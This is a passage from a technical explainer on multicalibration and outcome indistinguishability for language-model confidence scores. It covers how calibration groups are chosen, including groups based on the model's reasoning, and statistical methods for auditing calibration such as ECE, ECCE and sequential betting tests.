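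The two standards are equivalent, but their tolerances can differ greatly. Dwork and colleagues use a definition of multicalibration that limits the error within each group at each common score value. Their proof requires a test tolerance of α² × γ / m to guarantee a limit of α, where γ is the smallest group's share of all answers and m is the number of score values. With α = 0.1, groups as small as 5% and ten score values, the test tolerance is 0.00005.

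### What the stronger levels cost

At the first two levels, a score doesn't have to be much more complicated than the tests it must pass. If each test is a circuit of s logic gates, the score needs only a circuit of size proportional to s/ε², no matter how complicated the real pattern of right and wrong answers is. Dwork and colleagues build such a score by starting with 0.5 for every case. In each round, they look for a test with an advantage above ε and use it to adjust the score. Every adjustment brings the score closer to the truth by at least a fixed amount, so the number of rounds is at most proportional to 1/ε², and each round adds about the size of one test to the circuit.

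With oracle access, the score's size multiplies with every round instead of growing by a fixed amount, because the tests themselves call the score. A test with q queries needs q copies of the current score inside it, and the next version of the score includes that test. The bound becomes s × q^(c/ε²) for some constant c. With two queries, a tolerance of 0.1 and c = 1, the second factor is 2^100, or about 10^30. For code access, where tests may take longer as the program gets longer, the bound is doubly exponential in 1/ε².

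These are upper limits, but Dwork and colleagues also proved that some growth of this kind is unavoidable if the standard problem of counting k-cliques is as hard as it seems. A k-clique is a set of k points in a network, all linked to one another. They assume that counting the k-cliques among n points takes time that grows like n to a power proportional to k. If so, there are tests that take roughly n³ steps and make roughly n queries, and no score can pass them at a tolerance of 1/(100k) unless computing it takes nearly as long as counting k-cliques.

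The proof uses the fact that the number of k-cliques containing a given point equals the number of (k−1)-cliques among its neighbours. A test that can query the score for the smaller counts can therefore check a larger count with little computation. Repeating this for larger and larger cliques gives a family of fast tests, and a score that passes all of them must solve a problem that none of the tests could solve alone.

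A second proof uses a milder assumption, BPP ≠ PSPACE, which means that some problems solvable with a modest amount of memory have no fast randomized algorithm. It also rules out fast scores, but only when the tolerance shrinks as the cases get longer and the outcomes may take exponential time to generate.

The two proofs establish that an auditor who can query a predictor can find failures that an auditor with the same computing power would miss if given only a file of past scores. On that basis, Dwork and colleagues argue that auditors of high-stakes predictions should at least be able to query the predictor. However, both proofs use outcomes constructed to be hard, so neither shows that an ordinary assistant would need a lot of computation to produce confidence that withstands auditors with query access.

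### What 80% means for an answer that is already right or wrong

Australia's capital was Canberra before anyone asked an assistant about it. If the assistant answers "Canberra" with a confidence score of 80%, it is hard to see what would make 80% the true probability that the answer is correct. The randomness in how a language model picks its words doesn't make it true, because the score applies to an answer the model has already given.

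The usual readings of probability are hard to apply here. If 0.8 is a frequency, the share of right answers among similar cases, it depends on which cases count as similar. When described in enough detail, every pair is unique, and its frequency is 0 or 1. If 0.8 instead estimates a hidden true probability, that probability is also 0 or 1 for a factual answer. Dwork and colleagues also point out that data could never show whether outcomes in general come from chance or from fixed laws too complicated to compute.

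Outcome indistinguishability avoids the problem by judging the score as a whole. Suppose half of an assistant's answers are right, and no feasible test can tell which half. A confidence of 0.5 for every answer then passes all feasible tests, even though each answer is either right or wrong. On this reading, "50% likely correct" is part of a model of all the answers, and the claim is that observation can't refute the model. That claim is either true or false, and a single test with a large advantage would show that it is false.

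Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, reaches a similar position from philosophy. On this account, every probability comes from a prediction method, which turns selected features of a case into a number. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, the figure presumably came from data on women with the same gene mutation, and doctors who sorted patients differently could have given a different one. The event doesn't have to be in the future, as long as the method has no access to the outcome. The probabilities give a forecast of how many events in a set will occur, but not which ones, and this is useful even if everything is determined in advance.

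One answer can therefore have several defensible probabilities. Gopalan and Hu note that one calibrated forecaster can put the chance of rain at 60% and another at 30% for the same day, because the two numbers are averages over different sets of days. In the running example, a score based on subject gives 0.7 to medicine and 0.9 to geography, while a score based on the type of question gives 0.7 to questions that ask for a number and 0.9 to the rest. Both scores are perfectly calibrated, but a medical question that doesn't ask for a number gets 0.7 from the first and 0.9 from the second. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing which set to average over the *reference class problem*.

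Large disagreements of this kind can at least be fixed. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) shows that if two models differ substantially on many cases, a modest amount of data from the region where they differ is enough to improve at least one of them, and that repeating this makes the models approximately agree almost everywhere. In the example, accuracy on the disputed medical questions is 80%, so both scores are 10 points off. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), Roth and Tolbert argue that predicting many cases at once is easier to manage than finding the probability of a single case, which remains a problem.

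But two scores can agree and both be wrong. Both scores in the example give 0.7 to medical questions that ask for a number, but 60% of those answers are correct. Comparing the scores with each other would never reveal this error, while checking calibration again would, because once the disputed answers have moved to 0.8, these medical answers are the only ones left at 0.7.

Calibration even allows the same case to get different scores at different times. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, describe two equally common cases, one with the label 0 and the other with the label 1. A randomized predictor gives the first case a score of 1/3 two-thirds of the time and a score of 2/3 the rest of the time, and does the reverse for the second. It is perfectly calibrated, although the number a user sees depends partly on chance. Noarov and Roth proved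 that a deterministic predictor can pass any finite family of sample-access tests with essentially no more labelled data than a randomized one needs. A standard can therefore require that identical pairs always get the same confidence.

Dwork and colleagues considered a stricter standard, under which no test can distinguish the score itself from the true probability, and found it far too demanding. For example, one test rejects with a probability equal to the distance between the score and the real label. For factual answers, the true probabilities are 0 and 1 and match the labels, so the test never rejects them. It rejects the constant score of 0.8 in the running example 32% of the time. To pass with a tolerance of 0.01, a score would have to be within 0.01 of the label on average, which requires knowing almost every time whether the answer is right.

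The weaker standard does not specify which tests to use. As with groups, testing every possible set of answers would require a near-perfect score. Any practical family of tests is smaller, so a wrong model can pass it. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, consider this useful because whoever picks the tests also picks which errors matter. In their example, a self-driving car that mistakes a parked vehicle for a clear road makes a much worse error than one that overlooks some leaves. They argue that a predictor with an average error of 0.2 but a largest advantage of 0.01 can be preferable to one where both figures are about 0.1.

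A score that has passed its tests can also fail when testers get new information. For the computer-security answers that Fedorova and colleagues examined, the scores passed every test based on the question's topic but failed once testers could read the model's written reasoning. Dwork and colleagues show that this can't go on indefinitely, because whenever new information gives testers a substantial advantage, correcting the score brings it closer to the truth, and its initial distance from the truth is limited.

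### One score for many decisions

Simulated labels also help to explain omniprediction, the property that one score can serve users with different loss functions. When the labels are simulated, the score is exactly right by construction, so no competing rule can beat a user who picks the best action at each score value. If switching to real labels barely changes the average loss of either the user or the rule, the rule still can't beat the user by much. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* bases its central condition, *loss outcome indistinguishability*, on this argument. A score meets the condition if the difference between the two average losses is nearly the same with real and simulated labels, for every loss function and every competing rule under consideration.

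Suppose an assistant earns 1 point for a right answer, loses 3 for a wrong one, and gets nothing if it withholds its answer. At a confidence of p, the expected gain from answering is p − 3 × (1 − p) = 4p − 3, which is positive only when p is above 0.75. Models seem able to use their confidence this way. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and Ovsjanikov, 2026) found that models allowed to abstain withheld low-confidence answers almost optimally, and nearly all the answers they gave were correct. But even when a model applies the cut-off perfectly, its results depend on how good its confidence scores are, as the running example shows.

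| Confidence score | What the assistant withholds | Expected points | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every answer | Nothing | 200 | 200 |
| 0.7 in medicine, 0.9 in geography | All medicine | 300 | 300 |
| 0.7 if the question asks for a number, 0.9 if not | All questions that ask for a number | 300 | 300 |
| The accuracy of each of the four cells | Medical questions that ask for a number | 350 | 350 |

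All four scores are calibrated and predict their own results correctly. The constant score still earns the least because, with it, the assistant answers 250 medical questions on which its accuracy is 60%. Those answers gain 150 points and lose 300.

Loss outcome indistinguishability splits this into two conditions. First, following the score must earn the same points with real labels as with simulated ones, which calibration guarantees. Second, each competing rule must also earn the same points with both kinds of labels, and the constant score fails this condition. For example, the rule "answer everything except medical questions that ask for a number" would earn 750 × 0.2 = 150 points with labels simulated at 0.8, which is less than the 200 from answering everything. With real labels it earns 350.

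The second condition is a form of multiaccuracy. A right label earns 4 points more than a wrong one when the rule answers, and the label doesn't affect the points when the rule withholds. The gap between 350 and 150 is 0.2 points per question, which is 4 times the multiaccuracy error of 0.05 on the questions the rule answers. A score with calibrated multiaccuracy for those questions would have avoided this gap. When the competing rules are all yes-or-no, as here, calibrated multiaccuracy is enough for every bounded loss function, even non-convex ones.

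This guarantee applies to the total over all users, not to each group, so the clinic in the four-cell example could still lose by relying on the score.

The calculation also requires the stakes to be the same for every question. To forecast a total payoff, Höltgen requires the probabilities within each set of events with the same payoff to add up to the number of those events that occur. Suppose a wrong answer still loses 3 points in medicine but only 1 in geography, and the assistant answers everything with 0.8 confidence. The predicted score is 100 points from medicine and 300 from geography. The assistant actually loses 100 points in medicine and earns 400 in geography, for a total of 300 instead of the predicted 400. Perdomo and Recht argue that calibration is worth little beyond giving people a shared way to read forecasts. Höltgen replies that it also lets people predict what a policy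 will earn, but in this example that requires confidence to match accuracy in each subject.

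## Choosing the groups

Multicalibration guarantees calibration only for the groups that someone has named. In an example from Fedorova and colleagues, an assistant gets three equally common kinds of question, A, B and C. It is right on all of A, none of B and 60% of C, but its confidence scores are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the only group contains A and B, a correction can raise A's score to 1 and lower B's to 0, which matches the assistant's accuracy on both. C's score stays at 0.2, which is 40 points too low, yet the scores still count as perfectly multicalibrated. A developer can catch this mistake by counting the answers that belong to no group and putting them in their own group.

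### What a group needs

The developer must be able to tell whether a question-and-answer pair belongs to a group when the assistant answers. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) allow groups based on any feature of the prompt, or on information about the user, as long as it is available in deployment. "Answers that turn out to be wrong" is therefore not a usable group. Any confidence score above 0 is too high for its members, but nobody can identify them in advance.

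Hébert-Johnson and colleagues make the same point with a weather forecast. Over ten days, a forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain each day and another city a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that its sunny days were as sunny as the other city's but got much gloomier forecasts. That is true, but nobody could have known beforehand which days would be sunny, so the complaint doesn't show that the forecaster did anything wrong.

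A group also needs enough labelled answers at each score value, because multicalibration checks each value within the group separately. Suppose ten answers in a group share a score of 0.8, which is exactly right. There is a 12% chance that six or fewer of them are correct, and a correction would then lower the score to 0.6 or less. There is also an 11% chance that all ten are correct, and a correction would then raise the score to 1. Detommaso and colleagues found that a standard correction algorithm overfits in practice, and they attribute this to estimates from small sets like this one. Their version stops when the next correction would affect too few answers.

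Finally, there has to be a reason to include the group, and Fedorova and colleagues distinguish two. A group is *externally important* if calibration within it is a requirement in its own right, as it is for medicine when a clinic relies on the answers. A group is *internally important* if it exposes errors that don't show up in the other groups. For example, including the group "answers whose reasoning considers two options" can make the score more accurate for everyone, even though nobody needs a guarantee for that group.

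Fedorova and colleagues also prove that extra groups can lower the Brier score only if they meet one of two conditions. Either they offer a more valuable correction than the existing groups at some step, or the confidence score still has too much error in them after the algorithm has finished with the existing groups. The proof assumes that the algorithm always makes the most valuable correction available. A developer can check the second condition by correcting the confidence score for the required groups first and then measuring the remaining error in each candidate group.

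### Ways to form groups

Subject labels are the easiest groups to justify, because a hospital understands what "medicine" means and can check a promise about it. Test collections such as MMLU come with subject labels, but developers have to label users' questions themselves. Existing labels may also be too narrow to give each group enough answers. For MMLU, Detommaso and colleagues had a language model merge the subjects into fewer, overlapping categories, such as law, medicine and security, and then refined the result by hand.

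Clustering needs no labels. Like the automatic grouping in QA-calibration, it starts from *embeddings*, vectors that represent the content of each question, and an algorithm then looks for clusters among them. Fedorova and colleagues reduced each embedding to 20 numbers and fitted a Gaussian mixture, a model that describes the data as overlapping clusters and gives each question a probability of belonging to each one. They put a question in every group for which its probability was at least average. On MMLU this produced 39 groups, and 38% of the questions belonged to more than one.

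The clusters matched real subjects fairly well. One contained 62 of the 63 high-school chemistry questions and 28 of the 31 college chemistry questions. But clusters don't come with names, and they can merge subjects that a regulator would want to keep separate. Detommaso and colleagues also fed the initial confidence score into their clustering, so that the members of a group would be similar in accuracy as well as content.

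A developer can also ask a language model yes-or-no questions about each pair. Detommaso and colleagues call this self-annotation when the model that wrote the answer also does the labelling. Their examples include whether a question requires at least high-school knowledge, whether it concerns mathematics and whether it is ambiguous. People can understand the resulting groups, and adding another one only takes another question. But every question adds cost and delay each time the assistant answers, and a weak model may label badly. A model can also propose the groups. Detommaso and colleagues had one read questions from their datasets and propose a classification with 23 categories, including geometry, common misconceptions and hypothetical scenarios.

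The last option is to list features and let an algorithm search for the groups. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that many engineers at Meta struggled to define groups by hand and had no guidelines for doing so. Its method needs only features, such as a user's age and country, not group definitions such as "adults in the US". This suits a developer who mainly wants a more accurate score, but one who has promised calibration in medicine should still name medicine as a group and check calibration there.

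Whatever the method, it is safer to fix the groups before looking at the labels in the calibration set. Otherwise the search can pick out sets of answers that were right or wrong by chance, and the correction will fit that chance pattern. Fedorova and colleagues built their clusters on a separate sample and then kept them unchanged.

### Groups based on the model's reasoning

A model's written reasoning can reveal when an answer is unreliable. Fedorova and colleagues tested groups based on this reasoning, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on four question sets: MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, and two short-answer sets, TriviaQA and PopQA. The model's accuracy ranged from 83% on MMLU to 21% on PopQA. To get the initial confidence score, the researchers asked the model in a separate call whether its answer was correct, then divided the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True"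 and "False".

A second model, Gemma4-31B, then read only the reasoning and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, treats at least two answers as plausible, takes back an earlier claim, or checks a key step by a second method. Each question defined one group, and the groups varied widely in size. Of 14,609 answers, 53% came with explicit uncertainty and only 3% with explicit certainty.

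The computer-security answers described earlier show how much accuracy can differ between these groups. At a mean confidence of about 76%, 17 of 34 answers (50.0%) were right when the reasoning had treated several answers as plausible, compared with 48 of 53 (90.6%) otherwise. The researchers chose this example from 39 topics and ten questions as an illustration, so the 40-point gap is probably larger than usual.

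The effect on the Brier score is better evidence, because it covers all the held-out answers:

| Groups used for the correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| All answers as one group | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

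Adding reasoning groups to topic groups lowered the Brier score by 11.3% on MMLU, 15.0% on MMLU-Pro, 12.4% on TriviaQA and 4.5% on PopQA. The PopQA gain is the least certain because it is about as large as the standard error of each score.

The initial score left a lot of room for improvement because it barely separated right answers from wrong ones on MMLU or MMLU-Pro. On MMLU, plain calibration of the initial score reached a Brier score of 0.137, while giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the overall accuracy, would produce 0.139. The reasoning groups might add less to a more informative initial score.

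Using reasoning groups alone also improved calibration within topics, although the correction never used the topics. On all four question sets, it reduced both the average error across topics and the error in the worst topic, compared with plain calibration. This seems to be because the same mistake recurs across subjects. In each of six MMLU topics examined, among answers with initial confidence above 90%, plain calibration left the score too high when the reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low when it did not. A single correction could therefore help in every topic.

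Topic groups are still useful. In the worst PopQA topic, the mean squared calibration error was 0.436 after plain calibration, 0.192 with reasoning groups and 0.090 with topic groups. An error of 0.192 corresponds to a typical gap of about 44 points between confidence and accuracy. Some of that gap is noise, since the smallest topics have few answers, but a developer who has promised calibration by topic should include topic groups.

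Reasoning groups also worked better on new question sets. The researchers corrected the score on one question set and tested it on another, for all twelve pairings. Topics and reasoning together beat topics alone every time, and reasoning alone had the lowest Brier score in eleven of the twelve. This is probably because "expresses uncertainty" means the same thing everywhere, while topics found in one question set may fit another badly. But even with reasoning groups, correcting on PopQA and testing on MMLU made the Brier score slightly worse, 0.240 compared with 0.233 without correction.

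The labelling can take little compute. When a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, answered the ten questions, adding its groups to the topics still lowered the Brier score on all four sets, though by less. The researchers also tried groups that need no second model, based on the length of the reasoning and the frequency of phrases such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think". These groups achieved about 60% of the full improvement on three of the sets and about 20% on PopQA.

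The questions have to suit the task. In a test on predicting whether a response was unsafe, adding the ten general questions to topic groups lowered the Brier score only from 0.107 to 0.106. Adding five more questions, such as whether the reasoning described a concrete way the response could cause harm, lowered it to 0.102. However, the error in the worst topic rose from 0.068 with topics alone to 0.106 with all fifteen questions.

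These groups only need a stable statistical link with errors, so the written reasoning doesn't have to be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. Fedorova and colleagues never use the corrected scores as a training reward, so training doesn't reward the model for writing reasoning that raises them. A developer who did train on the scores could weaken the link. Outside auditors can't check these groups unless the developer lets them see the reasoning.

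### Why more groups can make a score worse

Fedorova and colleagues show that adding groups can move a score further from the truth. Their example uses questions A, B and C again and adds a second group containing all the answers. The algorithm repeatedly picks the group and score value where a correction would lower the Brier score most, and changes the score of those answers to their actual accuracy.

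| | A | B | C | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | |
| Initial score | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Corrected for one group (A and B) | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| Corrected for that group and all answers | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

With the new group, the algorithm first corrects A and C together, because that lowers the Brier score by 0.24, while correcting A or B alone would lower it by only 0.21. A and C both have a score of 0.2 and their combined accuracy is 80%, so the algorithm moves both to 0.8. B already has a score of 0.8, so all three kinds of question now share one score. A and B belong to exactly the same groups, so no later correction can separate them. At the tolerance in the example, the algorithm stops after this step.

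A tighter tolerance would not solve the problem. The algorithm would go on to assign 0.5 to A and B and 0.6 to C. These values are perfectly multicalibrated, but their Brier score is 0.25, still almost twice the 0.13 the algorithm reached with one group.

The added group is an ordinary one, since any standard that includes plain calibration has to include it. A group made up of C alone would have done better, because with a tight enough tolerance the algorithm would have given all three kinds their true accuracy, for a Brier score of 0.08. No general rule predicts which additions will help, so developers should compare Brier scores on held-out answers with and without each new set of groups.

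### Is the choice arbitrary?

If the guarantee depends on the groups, someone can always ask why these groups were chosen. Lily Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, raises this objection to the common claim that a score calibrated within groups means the same thing for everyone. In Hu's example, Emily is a white 20-year-old woman with a risk score of 8, which stands for 80%. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs for 80% of white people and 80% of 20-year-olds, but for 67.5% of women and 70% of white 20-year-old women. The score is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex, and calibration gives no reason to treat any one of these figures as Emily's risk.

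Hu argues that adding more groups would not solve the problem, because only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group. For any other predictor, one can define a group that contains only the cases it gets wrong, and the predictor is miscalibrated on that group. Hu accepts that multicalibration may improve accuracy, but denies that it makes equal scores mean the same thing unless someone has first solved the reference class problem for every individual.

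Hébert-Johnson and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They imagine an auditor who waits for the outcomes and then finds a set of people who did better than predicted. The developer may have been lazy and overlooked these people's potential, or the people may have been lucky. The researchers hold the developer responsible for exactly those groups that someone could have identified efficiently from the available data. So the developer should choose a class of computations, such as all combinations of four attributes or all small decision trees, rather than a list of groups, and protect every sufficiently large group that the class can identify.

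For an assistant, this rule covers far more groups than any list could. With twenty yes-or-no properties, there are 77,520 ways to choose four and specify an answer to each. One such group might be "medical questions about children, in Spanish, that ask for a number". The rule covers that group if it is large enough, even if nobody thought of it. The labelled data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so a class this large is still feasible.

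This reply makes the choice much less arbitrary, but someone still has to choose the properties and the class. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that if the data show only that borrowers belong to a disadvantaged community, no computation can identify the creditworthy ones. Similarly, if the error in the computer-security answers depends only on the reasoning, no combination of topic, language and question type would reveal it.

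Hu's objection is strongest against the claim that 80% is the one correct probability for a particular answer. Höltgen denies that the reference class problem is really a problem, because in Höltgen's view people construct probabilities rather than discover a unique true one for each event. A developer can choose groups without settling this dispute. A clinic that sends all its medical questions to an assistant will be affected by the assistant's errors on those questions, whatever the true probability of any single answer, and that is enough reason to make medicine a group.

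A developer also can't avoid choosing groups by protecting every possible one. Some of those groups contain a single question, so protecting them all would require a score of 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one. The developer can do this on the calibration set by copying the labels, but those labels contain no information about questions outside the set, which most new questions will be.

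In theory, multicalibration on a few well-chosen groups could guarantee that a score is correct, not merely calibrated. Burhanpurkar, Deng and colleagues (2021) study how to construct such groups in *Scaffolding Sets*. Fedorova and colleagues expect that groups chosen for practical reasons will usually not meet the statistical conditions for such guarantees.

Critics can also add to the list of groups. In the method from *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, a critic contests a score by proposing a rival one, and the cases on which the two differ substantially become a new group to check. The critic doesn't have to name the group or explain why it matters. When the process ends, the two scores may still differ on a small share of cases, perhaps 1%, few enough to send to human experts.

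## Checking whether a confidence score meets the standard

An auditor can check a score against a standard once the standard specifies its groups and tolerance. The auditor draws fresh labelled answers, fixes the groups and score bins, and measures the gap between confidence and accuracy in each cell (one group at one score value or bin). The auditor then estimates how much of each gap could be due to chance, adjusts for the number of cells, and reports the worst group with its uncertainty.

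### Before anyone sees the labels

The score should be tested on fresh answers, meaning ones that nobody used to build or correct it, because a correction can overfit its calibration set. The questions should resemble those users ask, but small groups need extra ones, because a random sample of 5,000 contains only about 50 from a group that makes up 1% of questions.

Answers to several wordings of one question tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less information than answers to the same number of unrelated questions. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), an audit of confidence scores for deepfake detection, had the same problem with material from 70 people, so it treated all the material from each person as one unit when computing uncertainty.

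The auditor has to fix the bins in advance because the choice of bins can determine whether a score passes. Suppose half of a group's answers have a score of 0.82 and 72% of them are right, while the other half have a score of 0.88 and 98% are right. With bins of width 0.1, all the answers share a bin in which average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is 0. With bins of width 0.05, the two halves fall into separate bins and the ECE is 0.10. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, warn that the freedom to choose bins lets analysts fudge results, deliberately or not, which is a particular problem for a regulator who wants one test for everyone. But if an assistant states only round percentages, each percentage can be its own bin and the problem mostly disappears.

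Another problem with bins that hold equal numbers of answers is that they can split answers that share a score. If the file happens to list the right answers together, one bin gets mostly right answers and the next mostly wrong ones. The deepfake audit first found significant calibration gaps between groups, then traced them to its handling of tied scores. After the fix, each group's measured error fell by a factor of two to four, and no gap between groups was significant.

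Auditors can sometimes estimate the error without a full set of labels. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show how to do this from a sample of right answers, an unlabelled sample of all answers, and the overall accuracy. In the running example, 80% of answers are right, and about 44% of the right ones are medical, so 35% of all answers are both medical and right. Half of all answers are medical with a confidence of 0.8, so 40% should be both medical and right. The shortfall is 5 points over all answers, which matches the 10-point gap within medicine found earlier because medical answers are half the total. The method fails if the sample of right answers is unrepresentative, for example because easy answers are quicker to confirm.

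### Size and evidence

Suppose 100 medical answers have a score of 0.8 and 74 of them are right, a gap of 6 points. Even if the score were perfectly calibrated, the accuracy would vary from sample to sample, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points. The gap is 1.5 standard errors. A perfectly calibrated score would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six, so this is weak evidence of overconfidence.

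If 74 of 100 answers given 80% confidence are right, the 6-point gap is weak evidence either way. Its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 14 points, so an auditor with a tolerance of 5 points can't yet pass or fail the score. If 740 of 1,000 answers were right, the same gap would be 4.7 standard errors, and the interval would run from about 3 to 9 points. That would show that the score is too high, but not that it is too high by more than 5 points. With 100,000 answers, a gap of half a point would be 4 standard errors but would hardly matter to users. An audit should therefore report the size of a gap and its standard error, and pass a group only when the whole interval lies within the tolerance.

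### Allowing for many cells

An audit that covers 50 domains with 10 score bins each has 500 cells. If every cell is perfectly calibrated and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, about 25 will fail by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of cells. A cell then fails only if its gap exceeds about 3.9 standard errors, compared with 2 for a single test. For a cell of 100 answers scored at 0.8, that is almost 16 percentage points, so the audit would usually miss a real error of 10 points.

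The number of answers in each cell matters more than the number of cells. Ten times as many cells, each still with 100 answers, would raise the threshold only from 3.9 to 4.4 standard errors. Futami and Ishida prove a general version of this. For a fixed sample, their bound on the error in estimating the worst cell's contribution grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups times the number of bins. But that contribution weights the cell's gap by its share of answers, so the bound can be small even when the gap in a rare cell is poorly estimated.

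The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than necessary when groups overlap, because their errors are correlated. The auditor can instead use the simulated labels from outcome indistinguishability, simulating a label for every answer, finding the worst group, and repeating this a thousand times. If fewer than 50 of the simulated audits have a worst group at least as bad as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

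Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether any badly calibrated group exists. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023) tests for this without trying to identify the group. The test takes less data than identifying the group would, and a developer can use it to decide whether a more detailed search is worthwhile.

The worst group in an audit usually looks worse than it is, because the auditor picked it for its large gap. Among 50 perfectly calibrated groups, each with 100 answers at 0.8 confidence, the largest gap would average about 10 percentage points. A fresh sample from the worst group gives a fairer estimate.

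All of this assumes that the auditor decides beforehand which answers to label and how many. In practice, people often label 10 to 50 cases, follow up whatever looks suspicious, and stop when they have found something. Someone who runs an ordinary significance test after every case and keeps going long enough will eventually get a significant result, even from a perfect model. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) replaces the test with a series of bets. The auditor starts with 1 unit of money and bets, case by case, that some group falls below a required accuracy. If every sufficiently large group meets the requirement, the bets don't gain money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, whichever cases the auditor chooses to look at next.

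The same bet can test whether answers scored 0.8 are overconfident. If the auditor bets that their accuracy is 60%, each wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.4/0.2 = 2 and each right answer multiplies it by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Nine wrong answers out of 20 bring the money to about 22 units, which is enough to reject the score. The method is less useful for showing that a score meets the standard, because a targeted search that finds no failing group rules one out only if the search would eventually have found any that existed.

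### Measures of a group's error

An auditor still needs a way to combine the gaps within a group into one number. The group's ECE averages their absolute values. Detommaso and colleagues average their squares instead, in the *group average squared calibration error*:

gASCE = Σ Pr(f(x) = v | x in g) × (a(v) − v)²

Here a(v) is the group's accuracy at score v. This number equals how much the group's Brier score would fall if the developer replaced each score v with a(v).

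The *estimated cumulative calibration error* (ECCE) avoids bins. The auditor sorts the group's n answers by score, adds up the differences between label and score, and finds the range of scores with the largest total in either direction:

ECCE = (1 / n) × max over i ≤ j of |Σ (y(k) − f(x(k)))|, with k running from i to j

The measures respond differently to the same average gap. Suppose a group uses ten score values equally often.

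| Error pattern | ECE | gASCE | ECCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value 4 points too high | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.04 |
| One value 40 points too high, the rest exact | 0.04 | 0.0160 | 0.04 |
| Values alternately 4 points too high and too low | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.004 |

Squared error is the best of the three at exposing one very bad score value. ECCE barely detects the alternating pattern, because neighbouring errors cancel. Doing without bins is often worth this drawback, since real errors tend to run in one direction over a range of scores.

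ECCE is also less noisy. On 100 answers with evenly spread scores, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.1 with ten bins and about 0.14 with twenty, but an average ECCE of at most about 0.065. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that the ECCE of a calibrated score shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Their version of ECE, which weights bins by width, does not shrink to zero if the bins keep getting narrower and never hold more than a fixed number of answers. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) adds that a measure with no arbitrary settings has advantages for checking regulatory compliance.

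To tell whether an ECCE is larger than chance would produce, the auditor divides it by the sampling noise:

σ = (1 / n) × √(Σ f(x)(1 − f(x)))

For a calibrated score, the ratio of the ECCE to σ averages about 1.6 in large samples. *Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation* (2022) gives the ratio's limiting distribution, which implies that it exceeds 2.5 only about 5% of the time. Tax and colleagues use the plain ECCE to judge whether miscalibration is large, and the ratio to judge whether there is evidence of any. In their example, two scores both have an ECCE of 0.05, which is 20σ for one and 2σ for the other. If the scores are near 0.8, the first was tested on about 25,600 answers and the second on about 256.

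### How group size changes the verdict

An auditor who reports only the worst group has to decide how much a group's size should count. Suppose an assistant gives a score of 0.8 to 10,000 answers and is overconfident in three overlapping groups of them.

| Group | Answers | Gap | Gap × share of answers | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5,000 | 8 points | 4 points | 14.1 |
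| Drug doses for children | 400 | 30 points | 1.2 points | 15.0 |
| One rare disease | 10 | 40 points | 0.04 points | 3.2 |

The worst group is different in each of the last three columns. The rare disease has the largest plain gap, with only 4 of 10 answers right, but about three in 500 perfectly calibrated groups of that size would do as badly by chance. Weighting by share makes medicine the worst group and gives the children almost no weight.

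Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, weight by sampling noise. Their *multicalibration error* is

M = max over g of ECCE(g) × σ / σ(g),

where σ(g) is the noise in group g and σ the noise over all answers. When groups have similar scores, this multiplies a group's error by roughly the square root of its share, and here it picks the doses for children.

Guy and colleagues show how much this matters with census data from California. They trained a model to predict whether a household had a tablet computer, corrected its overall calibration, and measured calibration in up to 1,000 randomly generated groups, some with as few as ten members. The correction lowered the multicalibration error, which includes the noise weighting, from 0.057 to 0.017. Without that weighting, the worst group's ECCE rose from 0.41 to 0.53, so an auditor would have concluded that the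 correction had made calibration worse. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECCE of about 0.2 in groups of around ten members.

After the correction, the overall ECCE was 0.0037, slightly less than chance alone would produce. But the multicalibration error was 0.017, about six times the noise, so at least one group was still miscalibrated.

The measure has two weaknesses. When overall calibration is poor, that error tends to dominate the maximum and hide errors in smaller groups. In the California data, the multicalibration error before the correction equalled the overall ECCE. The weighting also depends on the audit sample. Labelling more answers about a rare disease reduces that group's noise and can make it the worst group even if the assistant hasn't changed. A developer who has promised calibration in medicine should therefore publish the gap and interval for medicine as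 well as the multicalibration error.

### Errors that no sample can measure

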